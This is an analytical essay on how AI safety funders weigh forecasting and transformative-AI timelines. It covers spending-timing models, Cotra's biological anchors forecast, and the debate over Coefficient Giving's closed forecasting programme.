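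The formula works for one person at a time, but funders usually have several advisers, who may draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If experts came to believe that extinction-level pathogens would soon be cheap to make, the superforecasters in FRI's study would on average nearly double their estimates of extinction from AI, while the concerned experts would lower theirs by about a fifth. If nobody had built an aligned AGI by 2070, the concerned experts would raise their estimates by half and the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken this scenario to mean that nobody had built AGI at all.

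FRI has a second measure for such cases, which it calls the value of discrimination:

disagreement now − [q × disagreement after a yes + (1 − q) × disagreement after a no]

A question's value for settling a disagreement is negative if the two people expect its answer to drive them further apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggests that disagreements about AI risk are hard to narrow with forecasting questions, since even the best question its 22 participants found was expected to close very little of the gap between them.

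Suppose two advisers put the risk at 10%, and there is an even chance that an AI system will cause a serious accident within five years. One adviser would raise the estimate to 15% after an accident, because it would show that the systems are dangerous, and lower it to 5% otherwise. The other would do the opposite, because an accident would frighten governments into acting. FRI's formula scores the question of whether the accident will happen at about 4.5% for each adviser, higher than all but one of the superforecasters' averages. But a funder who averages their advice will estimate the risk at 10% whether or not the accident happens, and will make the same grants. The funder could find out that the forecast isn't worth buying by asking both advisers beforehand how they would interpret each answer.

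## How do shorter or longer timelines change what to fund, and when?

The arrival date of transformative AI should often affect which grants a funder makes, because some kinds of work take years longer than others to do any good.

### How long the work takes

The team in the invented $2 million example needs two years to build its test for hidden abilities, and AI companies might take another year to start using it. If dangerous systems appear in eighteen months, the grant achieves almost nothing, however good the test is. If they appear in ten years, companies can use the test for seven years beforehand, though the researchers may have to rebuild it for new kinds of models.

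The delays in this table are rough illustrations, and real projects can take much more or less time.

| Work | Steps before it helps | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures, such as extra checks before a release | Trained staff get access to the model | Weeks to months |
| Applying an existing safety method | An experienced team adapts it to current models | Months to 2 years |
| Training researchers | People apply, learn, find jobs and start producing results | 2 to 5 years |
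| Legislation | Politicians draft and pass a law, and officials write rules and enforce them | 2 to 7 years |
| Basic research | Researchers find an idea, test it and make it work on real systems | 5 to 15 years |

Some of this work has to happen in sequence. A law that makes companies test for hidden abilities can't work until somebody has built a reliable test, and regulators need trained staff to judge the results. Doubling the budget won't halve the time this takes. A funder who wants the law to work by 2032 may have to pay for the test in 2027, before anyone knows whether the law will pass.

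Money that arrives after the critical period may do very little. If people have already lost control of AI systems, a new researcher can't undo that, and if AI systems are doing the safety research, a recent graduate won't add much. The transition could take years, with no clear date when safety grants stop being useful. Even so, funders should attribute most of a grant's benefit to the years before AI transforms the world.

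### Ord's case for building capacity first

Toby Ord set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. Somebody who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may discover that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway. People who do the work later know more about the problem.

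Other kinds of work are better done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner saves more wasted effort. Skills last for the rest of a career, so people benefit from learning them young. Recruits can recruit others, and Ord thought one early hour of building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. He was least certain about research that has to go through many stages in order. It needs an early start, but his examples from business suggested a lead of only a couple of years.

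Ord therefore recommended spending ten years on growth, training and finding the right direction, with more research on specific risks in later decades. He thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. His reasoning depended on a survey of experts in which the median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. That left 25 to 35 years, enough time for recruits to become experts.

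One reader replied that people join a field because somebody is already doing interesting research in it, and that they learn things by trying to solve a problem that they can't learn by planning. Ord agreed that some early research was necessary, but mainly because it helps a field grow and choose its direction. Open Philanthropy's early funding for MATS fits his advice well, because the training programme has had years to grow. A similar programme started in 2029 might come too late.

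### Why early arrival deserves extra weight

A year later, Cotton-Barratt argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that Ord's approach could neglect the possibility of AI arriving early. An extra researcher makes more difference if AI comes soon, because only the people already in the field can help, whereas many others will have time to work on safety if it comes late.

He compared work for AI arriving within 20 years (S, for soon) with work for AI arriving 20 to 70 years away (L, for later):

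value of S ÷ value of L = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [n(S) ÷ n(L)] × [r(L) ÷ r(S)]

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and r is the total effort people will put into it before the deadline. The last fraction has r(L) on top because returns diminish. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it, so one more unit of effort matters less when the total is larger.

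Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for rough estimates of the three fractions. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on the early case was about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought that case was much less likely.

The first model leaves out growth, Ord's main point. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that a 1% increase in the work done so far would keep the total 1% higher permanently. The early and late cases then differ only in their probabilities and in how much work people have already done on each, for which the median ratio was 3. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two models.

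The estimates behind these results varied so much that combining the lowest answers to each question in the first model gives 0.12, while combining the highest gives 153. The probability that AI arrives soon has risen since 2015. With the other medians unchanged, the early case comes out ahead in both models if its probability is above 25%.

### Should funders save their money?

Funders can invest money and spend it later, which they can't do with researchers' time. At a return of 7% a year after inflation, $100 million becomes $197 million in ten years. The economist Philip Trammell has modelled how patient philanthropists, who care about the future almost as much as the present, should spend. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, summarise this line of research as finding that a patient donor who faces a low yearly risk of catastrophe should often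 invest now and give more later.

The usual reply is that the deadline may come before the donor gives the money away. Suppose a dollar does the same good in any year before transformative AI and none afterwards. If the chance of it arriving in the next year is h, then waiting a year turns a dollar's worth of good into an expected

1.07 × (1 − h)

Waiting is better only if h is below about 6.5%. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, or 4.4% a year, so waiting a year gains about 2%. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work is 2030, which implies about 16% a year, so waiting a year loses 10%. Their definitions differ, but the comparison shows how different timelines could lead two well-informed people to opposite conclusions about saving.

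Real funders can't usefully spend everything at once, because the best projects would run out. Their investments can also fail. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism community in October 2022, and more than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt the following month.

### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

Cook and Corlouer tried to calculate how fast funders should spend. They imagined one funder with $4 billion for AI risk, who each year can save it, pay for research, or pay for influence over the people building AI. Influence includes personal contacts with AI developers as well as government policy, so the two kinds of spending roughly match technical research and governance. With their main assumptions, the three stocks change each year as follows:

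money: rM − x − y

research: x^0.3 − 0.03R

influence: c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

M is the funder's money, R the stock of research, and I the stock of influence. The funder spends x on research and y on influence. The return r starts at 20% a year, because the community's wealth had been growing quickly, and falls towards 8.5%. Doubling the research budget makes research grow only 23% faster, and doubling the influence budget makes influence grow only 15% faster. Research loses 3% of its value each year as AI changes, while influence halves in under three years. c falls as more people compete for influence.

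Research and influence together make up preparedness, P. If AGI arrives, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(P − P₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. More preparation makes little difference at first, then a large difference around P₀, and then little again. A harder problem has a higher P₀, and s sets how steep the curve is. The funder chooses a spending plan to maximise

∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

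which adds up the chance of success in each possible year, weighted by the chance p(t) that AGI arrives then. The last term reduces the weight of later years by 2% a year, because some other disaster might make the work useless.

The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
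|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Timelines matter most when the problem is hard. A funder who has until 2050 can save until it has enough money to reach the range where extra spending makes the most difference, while one who expects AGI by 2030 has to spend now. In most cases the money should be split about equally between research and influence. If either can fully replace the other, nearly all of it should go to research, which is cheaper in the model. If neither can, the funder should buy influence quickly, because it starts with much less influence than research.

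Cook and Corlouer also tested a "fire alarm", a warning that lets the funder spend some of its remaining money just before AGI arrives. Spending 10% of that money over the last six months improved the result by 36%, and spending 20% over the last year improved it by 56%. The warning also made it better to spend more beforehand. A funder might therefore keep some money in reserve, but would need a way to recognise the warning and a plan for spending the money.

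These numbers depend heavily on guesses. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had thought about some of them for only five minutes. The model leaves out safety research that other people pay for and assumes that spending can't delay AGI. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found it very odd that the heaviest spending came after the most likely year for AGI, and wondered if this was a reason to reject the model.

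*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model, in which the best spending rate never goes above 5% a year, even if AGI is likely to come soon. One reason may be that money left over after AGI arrives safely has some value in this model, while Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about safety. With short timelines, the choice between the two models changes the best spending rate by at least a factor of five, about as much as the full range of timelines in Cook and Corlouer's table does.

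The AI safety funders with known plans expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026. That is more than 35% of the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer used as their starting figure, but the donors' wealth has changed so much that outsiders can't easily work out what share of it they now give each year.

### A fellowship or a project that is ready now?

Suppose transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving in three years and a 50% chance of arriving in 15. A funder has $10 million to spend on either a fellowship programme or a research project that can start tomorrow.

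The fellows produce nothing useful for four years and then two units of safety work a year until transformative AI arrives. The research project produces ten units within two years. If AI takes 15 years to arrive, new designs will have made six of the project's ten units obsolete.

| Choice | AI in 3 years | AI in 15 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 0 | 22 | 11 |
| Project that is ready now | 10 | 4 | 7 |

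The fellowship is better on average, despite a 50% chance that it comes too late to help. The funder should prefer the project only if the chance of AI arriving in three years is above 64%.

Cotton-Barratt's argument can put the project ahead of the fellowship. If fewer people will have worked on safety by the earlier date, each unit is worth more. The project scores higher than the fellowship if a unit in the three-year case is worth more than 1.8 times a unit in the 15-year case. If it is worth three times as much, the project scores 17 and the fellowship still scores 11.

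The funder could also change the fellowship to a short course for experienced engineers, who might start useful work after one year instead of four. If they were as productive as the other fellows, the programme would produce four units in the early case and 28 in the late one, for an average of 16. With another $10 million, the funder could pay for both the original fellowship and the project. That would produce ten units if AI came early and 26 if it came late, which may be better than funding two fellowships that compete for the same applicants.

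### The biological anchors report

Open Philanthropy's best-known attempt to estimate when transformative AI would arrive was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers. She told the podcast AXRP, in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), that she counted AI as transformative if it made the economy grow ten times faster, doubling about every two and a half years instead of every 25.

The report is called "biological anchors" because it uses brains and evolution to guess how much computation it would take to train such an AI system. The method has five main steps:

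1. Estimate how much computation a human brain performs, and assume that the AI model needs a similar amount to run.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a model of that size. This depends on how long the model has to work before it can learn whether it did well, which is about a second for predicting text and could be much longer for planning a project.
3. Make other estimates, including one based on all the computation in animal brains throughout evolution, and average them according to how plausible they seem.
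4. Forecast how much computation developers will be able to use each year, from their spending, the price of computing and improvements in algorithms.
5. Compare the amount available with the amount needed to get the probability for each year.

Cotra gave an 80% chance that the AI methods of 2020 could produce transformative AI with some large but achievable amount of computation. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and she gave a 15% chance that it would arrive by 2036.

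In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%, and gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives her new median as 2040. Her estimates changed mainly because she now thought AI would only need to automate most AI research to be transformative, since the resulting systems could soon automate everything else. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. She worried that she might have changed her estimates too little, because she was reluctant to admit how wrong she had been, or too much, because most of her friends believed in short timelines and she rarely heard anyone argue that hers were too short.

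Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews Cotra's forecast. She was right that AI would keep improving as developers used more computation, and she came close on how much they would spend. Her largest mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Together with smaller errors, this led her to predict that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold each year instead of the actual 10.7-fold. At constant growth rates, that difference shortens the time needed for a trillionfold increase from about 22 years to about 12.

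Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lowered that rate of improvement, about 68% a year, because she thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower. John Crox later put Epoch AI's newer data into a version of the model by Tom Davidson, and the median forecast moved to 2030. This shows that a forecast's structure can be mostly right and its date still decades out because of one number, though it doesn't prove that 2030 is right.

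The report had also given less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, had pointed out that Cotra used single numbers for important inputs, such as the speed of algorithmic progress, when she should have used ranges. Ranges would have made early dates look more likely.

### Did the report change any grants?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks forecasts like this one did harm. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement had bad timelines, and that these beliefs "were in control of funding". He invited others to check this claim.

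The public evidence doesn't clearly support him. Open Philanthropy started making AI grants five years before the report, and Karnofsky had already put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, so Cotra's 15% was a reason to continue with its existing approach. When she more than doubled that figure in 2022, she wrote that in theory Open Philanthropy should move money to AI from other risks, such as pandemics. This made no difference in practice because it already wanted to spend more on AI and was short of people to find and assess grants. She expected the biggest change in her own behaviour would be sounding more urgent when recruiting.

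A late median forecast for AI's arrival could still have done harm that a list of grants doesn't show. Staff who expected AI in the 2050s may have felt less pressure to hire grantmakers quickly, and a shortage of grantmakers limited their spending. In Cook and Corlouer's medium case, moving the median from 2050 to 2030 triples the best spending rate. If Open Philanthropy had used a 2030 median and hired accordingly, it might have grown much sooner.

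The published forecast may also have differed from what some people around the funder believed. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a private 2018 talk by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously, but asked the audience to keep this secret in case it encouraged others to start building AI. This is one person's memory of unnamed speakers, so it's weak evidence about what Open Philanthropy's own staff thought.

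### What Coefficient Giving changed

Better evidence comes from May 2026, when Coefficient Giving's AI staff described their work while recruiting grantmakers. They said they fund new proposals, renew and expand earlier grants, and create new organisations. As their timelines shortened, they shifted towards creating organisations, a form of active grantmaking, in which the funder identifies a gap and recruits someone to fill it instead of waiting for applications. Nobody had sent a good proposal for some important gaps. Active grantmaking takes much more staff time per dollar, so they closed one of their open requests for proposals to make room for it.

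Later in the year, Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind to find founders who would build institutions to work on AI safety problems that nobody is responsible for. Shorter timelines also seem to have affected the funder's work outside AI safety. It offered $10 million to $30 million for projects on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI, with a particular focus on the world's poorest people.

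Funders who expect short timelines may still have reason to start new organisations. These usually take years to become useful, but waiting for others to propose them can be even slower. If nobody has applied to fill a gap, the funder may wait another two years for a proposal, while a founder it recruits this month might have a team working by next spring. Recruiting founders works best for projects that use existing methods, such as auditing AI models. It's harder to justify for an institute that first has to train its own researchers.

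Closing a request for proposals can also shut out good ideas from outsiders that the funder's staff would never have thought of. Active grantmaking relies more on the staff being right about what is missing.

Coefficient Giving still funds work that takes years to produce results. Its recent grants to Epoch AI and BlueDot Impact each last three years, and many of BlueDot's students will need longer than that to become useful researchers. These grants are reasonable for a funder that is unsure when transformative AI will arrive, but they would be hard to defend if it were confident of arrival by 2028.

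### Would better timelines research change much?

Some people think most good grants are good on any plausible timeline, so more research on timelines won't change much. One reader of Cotra's 2022 update thought disagreements about timelines rarely mattered for decisions, and that arguing about them was useful mainly because it exposed other disagreements. Cotra wasn't sure her own changes of view mattered much either, though she thought it was worth showing outsiders that transformative AI could come soon.

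Cook and Corlouer's results partly support this. They estimated that in 2022 funders were spending at most 3% of their money a year, and every rate in their table is higher. A funder who trusted the model could have decided to spend faster without knowing whether AGI would come in 2030 or 2050. The date affected how much faster, with rates as different as 5% and 35% a year.

Ord doesn't expect the uncertainty to go away before transformative AI is almost here. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He argues for planning around the whole range, and thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for early arrival. People already working on AI safety may instead neglect projects that take five years or more.

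Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. On Kokotajlo's median of 2030, it would keep less than half. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, allowing for timelines will change which option is best about half the time. If he is right, the date matters a good deal for slow projects.

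Longer timelines also change which slow projects make sense. By 2035 there may be different leading AI companies, different governments and much stronger public opinions about AI. Ord therefore prefers plans that don't depend on the details of today's politics. This gives governance funders a reason to train people who can advise any government, and to be careful about spending ten years building a relationship with one party or company.

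In the fellowship example, learning the true date would let the funder choose the project if AI was three years away and the fellowship if it was 15 years away. The average result would rise from 11 units to 16, so the funder should pay up to about $3.1 million of its $10 million to find out. But a forecast that only raised the estimated chance of early arrival from 50% to 60% would be worth nothing, because the funder would still choose the fellowship. Most new research on timelines probably shifts estimates by small amounts like this.

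More forecasting is unlikely to change a funder's decision about emergency measures, which produce results quickly, or about a project that is already far better than the alternatives. It matters most for training programmes, new institutions and basic research that need roughly three to ten years to produce results, because serious forecasters disagree about whether that much time is left. Before paying for another forecast, a funder could list its grants in this range and work out how likely the early arrival of advanced AI would have to be for it to stop making each one.

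## Has paying for forecasting been worth it?

Open Philanthropy started paying for forecasting projects in 2015 and made forecasting a separate programme in 2024. Coefficient Giving closed the programme on 30 March 2026. That spring, forecasters argued in public about whether the money had improved any important decision.

### How a forecast should improve a decision

Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* gave the programme two goals: to produce more good forecasts on questions that matter for high-stakes decisions, and to make sure decision-makers take them into account. Politicians and officials often rely on vague judgements about the future, so after a war or a pandemic it is hard to tell whether they could have predicted it. If they wrote down probabilities, other people could score those forecasts and learn whose judgement to trust.

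The theory of change has roughly five steps:

1. Better methods produce more accurate probabilities. This assumes that methods that worked for elections also work for AI.
2. Forecasters answer a question that matters to a decision. This assumes that somebody can write the question precisely enough to score and still keep it useful.
3. The forecast reaches the person who will decide. This assumes that the forecasters have access to that person and arrive in time.
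4. The person decides differently because of it. This assumes that they trust the forecast and are free to act on it.
5. The new decision is better than the old one. This assumes that the forecast was accurate enough and that the person has good aims.

The strongest evidence is that forecasts can be made more accurate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock showed that choosing good forecasters, training them and combining their answers improves the accuracy of forecasts about elections and geopolitical crises. It is less clear that these methods also improve forecasts about AI, since superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

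The later steps are harder. One critic, commenting online on Tereick's announcement of the programme, imagined telling an official that Vladimir Putin has a 26% chance of losing power within two years. The official would probably want to know how Putin's departure would affect Ukraine or the risk of nuclear war, which the forecast doesn't cover.

Even a good warning can fail at the fourth step. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Nuño Sempere (2026) quotes an account of George Butler, an American official who described in advance how a conflict could escalate. Policymakers followed that path anyway because events had seemed to favour the optimists.

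### What the programme paid for

In *New Grantmaking Program*, Benjamin Tereick (2024) announced that he and Javier Prieto would work on forecasting full-time. Open Philanthropy's AI governance team had previously handled forecasting grants. Tereick and Prieto also ran Open Philanthropy's internal forecasting. Tereick didn't yet know which kind of project was most promising, so he expected to fund several kinds.

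Coefficient Giving lists four kinds of work that the programme supported. Some of the examples in this table are older than the programme itself.

| Kind of work | Example |
|---|---|
| Platforms and practical tools, including AI tools | $5.5 million to Metaculus |
| Research on forecasting methods | $6.3 million over three years to FRI |
| Tournaments on questions from the funder's other areas | $100,000 contract with Metaculus on the future of machine learning |
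| Getting decision-makers to use forecasts | Grant to ARLIS, a university laboratory, for the INFER forecasting platform |

The two large grants had different purposes. Open Philanthropy expected that it and its grantees would benefit from Metaculus's improved platform. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, FRI was to build a platform and test forecasting techniques that might improve public policy and reduce existential risk.

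By November 2025, Open Philanthropy had counted 31 forecasting grants worth more than $44 million, and the total later passed $50 million. One commenter put its forecasting grants for 2025 at $15.9 million, less than 2% of the $1 billion or more that it directed to all causes that year.

Coefficient Giving gave no reason in its notice for closing the fund. It still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI, so the closure doesn't show that it thinks forecasting has failed. But a forecasting project may now have to compete directly with an alignment team for the same money. In 2024, Tereick had talked about judging forecasting's success after five to ten years, but the separate programme lasted only a little over two.

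### The case for stopping

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), Marcus Abramovitch argues that nearly $100 million in forecasting grants from effective altruist donors has not led to demonstrably better decisions. He was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and has made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket, both sites where people bet on future events. He points out that he would gain status if people found forecasting useful, so he is arguing against his own interest.

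Abramovitch mainly compares forecasting with other causes that the same donors support. Animal welfare campaigners can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and the Against Malaria Foundation to about 200,000 lives saved. AI policy groups can at least show laws that passed or nearly passed. He thinks forecasters have nothing similar because they started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems to use it on, as cryptocurrency enthusiasts did.

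He also rejects hits-based giving as a defence, because a funder who bets on a large success has to stop when it doesn't come. This is right in principle, but how quickly to stop depends on how visible a success would be. Suppose a funder initially gives forecasting a 10% chance of a major success, and thinks outsiders would have had a 60% chance of seeing such a success by now. If they have seen none, the funder should lower the 10% to about 4%. If most of the work is confidential and outsiders would have had only a 20% chance of seeing a success, the estimate should fall only to about 8%.

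A commenter from Founders Pledge, a charity that has made forecasting grants, thought it was too early to know whether the spending had been worth it. That is a fair point about work aimed at governments, because most of that work is only a few years old. It is less convincing for forecasting platforms, which have had longer to find people who use their forecasts.

Abramovitch's leading theory is that the funding continues because forecasting has become part of effective altruist and rationalist culture. He thinks forecasting attracts people because it is fun to be right when others are wrong, and because they can tell themselves that correcting a market from 57% to 53% helps the world. Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, admitted in the 2024 discussion that he had spent more time on Metaculus and Manifold than he would endorse on reflection. Another participant replied that effective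 altruists were interested in forecasting long before these sites existed. Enjoyment probably explains why volunteers spend so many hours on the sites. The same culture may influence paid grantmakers, but Abramovitch offers no direct evidence that it does, and such influence wouldn't show whether the forecasts are useful.

In 2024, several critics proposed a market test: if forecasts helped companies make better decisions, companies would pay for them. One reply was that an executive risks embarrassment when a forecast proves them wrong but receives only a small part of the gain when it helps the company. Good Judgment does sell forecasts commercially, and the Swift Centre earns most of its money from organisations that want help with decisions.

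Whether customers will pay for a forecast is a better test of its value when the forecast is private. An AI company that wants advice on its safety rules can afford to buy it. But nobody has much reason to pay for a public forecast of AI risk that everyone else can read for free, so philanthropic money is easiest to justify for such forecasts.

### Did forecasting really cost $100 million?

Abramovitch says he got his figures by adding up totals in Open Philanthropy's and Coefficient Giving's spreadsheets. At least one detail was wrong. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* said that the Swift Centre had received millions, and he promised to correct this after someone from the centre denied it in a comment.

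The fund's own grants account for about half of Abramovitch's $100 million. The rest would have to come from other donors and from grants that Coefficient Giving classifies as AI. For example, Abramovitch counts investments in Manifold, but Tereick said Open Philanthropy never funded it.

People also disagree about how much forecasting receives each year. One commenter thought it got perhaps $10 million a year of the money for AI and the long-term future, and only when counting projects such as *AI 2027* and METR. Abramovitch estimated closer to $25 million. The $10 million figure looks too low if the Forecasting Fund gave $15.9 million in 2025.

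A total near $100 million is therefore plausible, but it depends heavily on what counts as forecasting. Adding Epoch AI's $68 million renewal to the $44 million in the fund's 2025 count would give $112 million. But most of Abramovitch's criticism is about platforms and tournaments, and it would be unfair to count the cost of Epoch's data against them.

### What the Forecasting Research Institute says it has achieved

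Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive and co-founder, answered Abramovitch at length. He acknowledged that his job gave him an interest in the outcome, and Abramovitch told him to assume that this interest would make him overrate forecasting.

Rosenberg's most important examples are confidential. He says FRI has informed AI companies' scaling policies, the rules about what safeguards they need as their models become more capable. It has also advised senior American national security officials and informed research at government agencies in the United States and Britain. FRI has shared case studies with its funders, but the public can't check whether its work changed anyone's decisions.

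A critic objected that AI companies' scaling policies are weak or ignored. The critic thought FRI might even have made them worse, because superforecasters give such low estimates of extinction risk. Rosenberg replied that the work so far was mostly about AI's contribution to biological and cyber risks, and about which safeguards would help. Superforecasters and specialists mostly agree on those subjects. His reply answers the worry about extinction estimates, but leaves open whether the companies would have adopted the same safeguards anyway.

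Rosenberg's best public example is about grantmaking. In FRI's 2022 tournament, participants predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. They also showed that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. He says these results helped prompt Open Philanthropy's request for proposals for better benchmarks, and the funder cited the tournament when it published the request.

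This example reaches the fourth step, because a funder acted on the forecasts. Suppose the roughly $25 million that Open Philanthropy's technical team spent on benchmarks for AI agents did twice as much good as its next-best use would have, and a quarter of that gain was due to the tournament. The tournament would then have been worth about $6.25 million, nearly as much as FRI's three-year grant. If only a twentieth of the gain was due to the tournament, that falls to $1.25 million. Nobody has published an estimate of how much more good the spending did than its next-best use, or of how much of the gain was due to the tournament.

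Rosenberg also points to citations of FRI's work in the International AI Safety Report, RAND reports and newspapers such as the New York Times. These show that people read the work, which is useful evidence for the third step, but a writer can cite a forecast without changing any conclusion.

Rosenberg would rather compare FRI with think tanks and research groups such as Epoch AI than with malaria charities, because the benefits of research are diffuse and hard to measure. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that forecasting is a good use of money. He has been disappointed by most attempts to measure the impact of think tanks. If funders can't tell whether think tanks work either, they have reason to be more doubtful about both think tanks and forecasting.

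He also says his own field's impact has been "far from the dream" he had for it, and typical experts and superforecasters have disappointed him with their forecasts of AI progress. FRI has documented their errors but hasn't yet identified experts whom decision-makers should trust instead, which would be much more useful. He wants more detailed research reports to accompany the forecasts, and more forecasters in FRI's studies who expect AI to transform the world soon.

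### How much better would decisions have to be?

A researcher who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, suggested estimating the benefit in parts. First estimate how much of an organisation's budget the forecasts influence, then how much better they make that spending:

benefit = budget × share influenced × improvement

If forecasts influenced a tenth of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026, and made those grants 5% better, the benefit would be worth $5 million. That would cover FRI's original grant of about $2.1 million a year, but less than a third of the $15.9 million that the Forecasting Fund reportedly gave in 2025. To cover the whole $15.9 million, the forecasts would have to make those same grants about 16% better.

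Governments have much larger budgets, so tiny improvements in their decisions could justify the cost of forecasting. Abramovitch distrusts such arguments because people are bad at estimating small effects. The researcher replied that a large organisation could work out what share of its budget is controlled by teams that use forecasts, by recording which teams use them and how much money each controls. Measuring how much better those teams' decisions became would still be difficult.

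Forecasting may also help in ways that don't depend on the probability it produces. The Founders Pledge commenter, a superforecaster, had investigated a grant to set up forecasting at a think tank on international security. Most people he spoke to cared more about having to write clear questions and find out where colleagues disagreed. They treated accurate forecasts almost as a side effect. He doubted that any important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%, so he saw little point in paying for ever more precise methods.

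Forecasting sites can also help people find talent. A lawyer said his record on Metaculus got him work with Epoch AI, including a report on how fast robot production could grow. Abramovitch objected that this only showed a forecasting record leading to another job in forecasting. He agreed that forecasting records were an acceptable way to find talented people, but thought funders had rarely used them. A funder that mainly wants to find AI safety researchers would probably do better with a training programme such as MATS, where applicants do AI safety research itself.

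### Tournaments, platforms and measurement

Some people who criticise forecasting tournaments defend other research about where AI is heading. In 2024, Lifland thought most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants were much less valuable than its AI safety grants, but he left Epoch AI out of the comparison. He found the publicly visible impact of Metaculus and INFER underwhelming for their cost. He belonged to a forecasting group and was doing AI forecasting research at the time.

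Two years later he was still much more enthusiastic about work such as *AI 2027* and Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations. In a tournament, many people usually spend a little time on each question, and the result is a number. A scenario or a long report takes a few people months, and it may give readers a new way of thinking about the problem even if its dates are wrong. Abramovitch expects the dates in *AI 2027* to look so aggressive in hindsight that people will stop listening to warnings about AI.

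Measurement, by contrast, gives funders a record of what has already happened, so METR and Epoch AI can publish their data without anyone having to agree about the future. Forecasters also need this data to extend trends and score forecasts.

Coefficient Giving's spending fits this view. Epoch AI's renewal comes to almost $23 million a year, more than the Forecasting Fund reportedly gave in 2025.

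Rosenberg would like funders to treat "AI measurement" as its own category, alongside technical safety research, governance and training people. It would include forecasts of AI's risks and benefits, and of how well particular policies would work. He agrees with a critic who said FRI should compete with other AI projects, since most of its money now goes to work on AI or on automating forecasts.

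If information had its own funding category, the same grantmakers could compare a panel of forecasters with a new dataset, and outsiders could see how much funders spend on it. But the grantmakers might get used to spending a fixed budget whether or not the projects were better than safety research. One way to avoid this would be to ask people who run other AI programmes which information they would pay for from their own budgets.

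Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools, suggested in 2024 that effective altruists could spend 5% to 30% of their resources on evaluation, forecasting and better reasoning for their own use. He compared forecasting to accounting, which rarely causes a dramatic decision but keeps an organisation on course. Five per cent of the $1.85 billion expected for AI safety in 2026 would be more than $90 million. The comparison can't justify a fixed share this large, because an organisation needs accounts whatever they show, while a funder should buy a forecast only if some possible answer would change a grant.

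### Could this work speed up AI?

Better information about AI can also help the people building it. A chart of steady progress may persuade investors to pay for larger models, and a hard benchmark gives companies a target. People who learn how AI progress works may use that knowledge to speed it up.

The last of these worries became a public dispute in April 2025, when three former Epoch AI researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize. The company builds simulated work tasks for training AI agents, and its stated aim is to automate all work. Some people in AI safety saw the launch as a sign that donors who had paid Epoch to inform the public had also helped people speed up AI.

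Mechanize shows that the risk is real, but its size is unclear, because the founders might have started a similar company without working at Epoch, and AI companies were already spending heavily on training agents. Donors still have reason to count the risk against grants for capability research, particularly if staff are likely to leave for companies that build AI. Coefficient Giving has renewed its support for Epoch, so it evidently thought the risk was worth taking.

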